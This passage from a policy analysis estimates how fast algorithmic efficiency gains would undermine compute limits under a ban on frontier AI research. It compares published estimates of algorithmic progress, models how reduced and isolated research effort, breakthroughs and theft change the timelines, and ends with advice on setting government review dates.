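The method assumes that all developers are equally skilled at any given date, which could make the estimated rate much too high or much too low. It also leaves out post-training, which has since become much more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relied on this study for its range of two- to sixfold a year.

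Most newer estimates are as fast or faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of running open models at a fixed test score, removes the effect of cheaper chips, and again finds about threefold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines an estimate based on running models with three based on training them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses scores on many different tests. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, a co-lead author of the 2024 study, now guesses tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The fastest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which found 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025 and predicts about 20-fold next.

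| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in computation | Years from 10²⁴ to 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | mainly running models | 2.5-fold | 5.0 |
| Ho and colleagues | pre-training | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| *The Price of Progress* | running models | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | all training | 10-fold | 2.0 |
| MIRI | catching up with leaders | 20-fold | 1.5 |

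The highest estimates of algorithmic progress rest on very few models. Analysts pick a capability level and fit a trend to the models that reached it with the least computation. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the computation. Extrapolating from this pair alone would imply a 244-million-fold improvement per year.

MIRI's figure also measures how fast followers match a level that leaders have already reached. Outsiders under an exclusive regime would be followers too, but recent followers could read papers, hire from the leaders and train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an early example of that last method. It kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training computation. The regime would block most of these methods, although outsiders could still learn from open models they had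 already downloaded. Threefold and tenfold are therefore reasonable low and high rates for the rest of the calculation.

### Slowing the research

A ban would reduce the number of people looking for better algorithms. Scher guesses that between 1 and 10 per cent of the earlier effort would remain, depending on how credible enforcement is.

The simplest assumption is that progress is proportional to effort. A tenth of the effort would then turn 4.2 years into 42, and a hundredth would turn them into 419.

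Researchers duplicate one another's work, so a field that loses half of them usually loses less than half its speed. Economists model this by making the speed of progress proportional to effort raised to a power λ between 0 and 1. A tenth of the effort gives 32 per cent of the speed if λ is ½, and 56 per cent if λ is ¼. Tadepalli also uses this exponent but points out that historical data are not enough to estimate it separately, so both values are assumptions.

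The table shows how many years it would take until the capability needs only 10²² FLOP. Without a ban, it would take 4.2 years at the threefold rate and 2 years at the tenfold rate.

| Speed of progress | Threefold rate, 10% of effort | Threefold rate, 1% of effort | Tenfold rate, 10% of effort | Tenfold rate, 1% of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| proportional to effort (λ = 1) | 42 | 419 | 20 | 200 |
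| λ = ½ | 13 | 42 | 6.3 | 20 |
| λ = ¼ | 7.5 | 13 | 3.6 | 6.3 |

The same guess about effort gives anything from under four years to more than four centuries. The top row is the least plausible. Several laboratories matched OpenAI's o1 within months of one another, which suggests that much of the industry's effort is duplicated. AI systems that do research would shorten all these times. If they made each remaining researcher ten times as productive, cutting effort to 1 per cent would have the same effect as cutting it to 10 per cent without them.

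Isolation could make the wait longer. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the useful amount of research depends on how well people can divide, coordinate and combine their work, as well as on how many people there are. Secret groups would do this badly because they could not publish or meet. If ten groups shared the remaining 10 per cent of effort and never exchanged results, each would have only 1 per cent. At the threefold rate and a λ of ½, a typical group would wait 42 years instead of 13, though the luckiest of the ten would wait less.

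The second is that ideas get harder to find. Algorithms improved threefold a year while the number of people working on them was also growing. Tadepalli's figures put that growth at about 2.4-fold a year at the leading companies. Without it, progress would slow even if nobody left the field. In Tadepalli's formula, each improvement gets harder as methods get better. With λ at ½ and the formula fitted to the threefold rate, the hundredfold fall takes about 12 years if effort stops growing, 37 years if effort drops to 10 per cent of today's level, and 118 years if it drops to 1 per cent.

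These longer figures are based on treating staff as the only input to research. Leading developers' stocks of chips have been growing even faster than their staff, by about 3.3-fold a year according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). If progress depends heavily on chips, banning research would slow it less than the formula suggests, and limiting chips would slow it more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) illustrates the effect of limiting chips. In its model, which includes no research ban, slower growth in computation delays the arrival of AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. The forecast assumes that AI research does not start to accelerate itself.

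### What hidden research could achieve

People who carried on the research would have few chips, so the delay also depends on how much a small group can discover with them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that eight H100s were enough for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations and, for each, added up the computation used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it.

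The most striking case is the transformer, whose inventors used one machine with eight older chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at full speed could repeat all the experiments in their paper in about 42 minutes.

Barnett's method errs in both directions. Papers leave out failed experiments, so discoveries took more computation than the papers report, and few of the papers tested whether an innovation still worked at large scale. The list also omits post-training and everything that closed laboratories kept secret. But researchers with plenty of chips had no reason to economise, whereas a hidden group would. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount used was growing 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median would be 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s, far more than a group could easily hide.

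Barnett counted innovations without measuring how much each one helped. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without particular improvements and comparing how much computation each version needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed only about eightfold, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes brought the total to less than a hundredfold at small scale, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

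Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to scale dependence, meaning that some methods save a larger share of computation in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that cuts the computation needed twofold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a thousandfold at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from their results to estimate that the move to the transformer cut the computation needed 352-fold at the scale of 2023. A later correction to the balance between a model's size and its training data cut it another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the gains the team could reconstruct.

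The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the researchers extended their results to runs thousands of times larger or more, which Epoch AI calls "heroically extrapolating". Nobody has tuned LSTMs as thoroughly as transformers, so a better LSTM might narrow the gap. The two changes still accounted for most of the gains when the researchers varied the key slope by 25 per cent. But the researchers ran no experiments on training data, which Epoch AI suspects is behind most recent progress, and their analysis ends in 2023.

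If they are right, small groups would progress more slowly than the headline rates. Cunningham and colleagues put the result at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At 1.5-fold, the hundredfold fall would take about 11 years even with no ban. Mertens and colleagues found the opposite, that better methods matter most among smaller models. Their measure, based on test scores, includes gains from post-training and from copying from stronger models. Small groups can do both, so governments should not count on the slower rate.

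The two large discoveries also differ in how easily a hidden group would have noticed them. The transformer beat the LSTM about eightfold in small experiments, so a group with a few chips would have seen its advantage at once, though it could not have fully exploited it. The correct balance between model size and training data was harder to find. An influential 2020 study recommended the wrong balance, partly because its models were too small, and a group limited to small trials might repeat that mistake for years.

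Even sixteen H100s could complete a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in under ten days. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the 352-fold gain at that scale. The limits in MIRI's draft would therefore keep hidden groups from discovering methods that help only in much larger runs, but not from using many of the methods that mattered up to 2023.

### How one breakthrough changes the estimate

All these calculations assume that algorithms improve smoothly. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress looks more like long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare design changes. The threefold average includes the gain from the transformer, so most years probably brought less than a threefold gain.

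A tenfold breakthrough would cover half of a hundredfold fall. Training models to reason before they answer was recently worth about tenfold on some tests, according to estimates that Epoch AI collected. Such a breakthrough would remove more years where ordinary progress is slower, taking about two years off the 4.2-year estimate, nearly seven off the 13-year one and 21 off the 42-year one. A change as large as the transformer at the scale of 2023 would complete the whole fall at once. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett raises the more speculative possibility of an approach so efficient that limits on computation become useless.

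Between 2012 and 2023 there was one change as large as the transformer, or about one in eleven years. At that rate, the chance of another within 4.2 years is roughly one in three. If a ban slowed breakthroughs and ordinary progress equally, the chance would stay the same, because the longer wait would offset the lower yearly rate of breakthroughs. This estimate is rough because it is based on a single event.

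A theft would have the same effect as a breakthrough. If the sanctioned project improved its methods threefold a year and a spy copied them after two years, the rival would gain ninefold at once. That would save two years for a rival that could also improve threefold a year, and six years for one that needed three years for each threefold improvement. By comparison, the atomic spies probably saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

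Governments should therefore set their review dates by the short estimates. If a government expected the controls to buy 42 years and they bought only four, its limits would be out of date before it considered lowering them. Governments could also reduce the uncertainty. According to Tadepalli, existing estimates differ most in the rate of efficiency progress they use, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that outsiders have only uncertain figures for the training computation of models since 2024. A government running an exclusive regime could order companies to hand over those figures. Each year it could also ask a small cleared team, using only public methods and a few chips, to reach a fixed test score with as little computation as possible. If the team needed much less than the year before, the government would know to lower its limits early.
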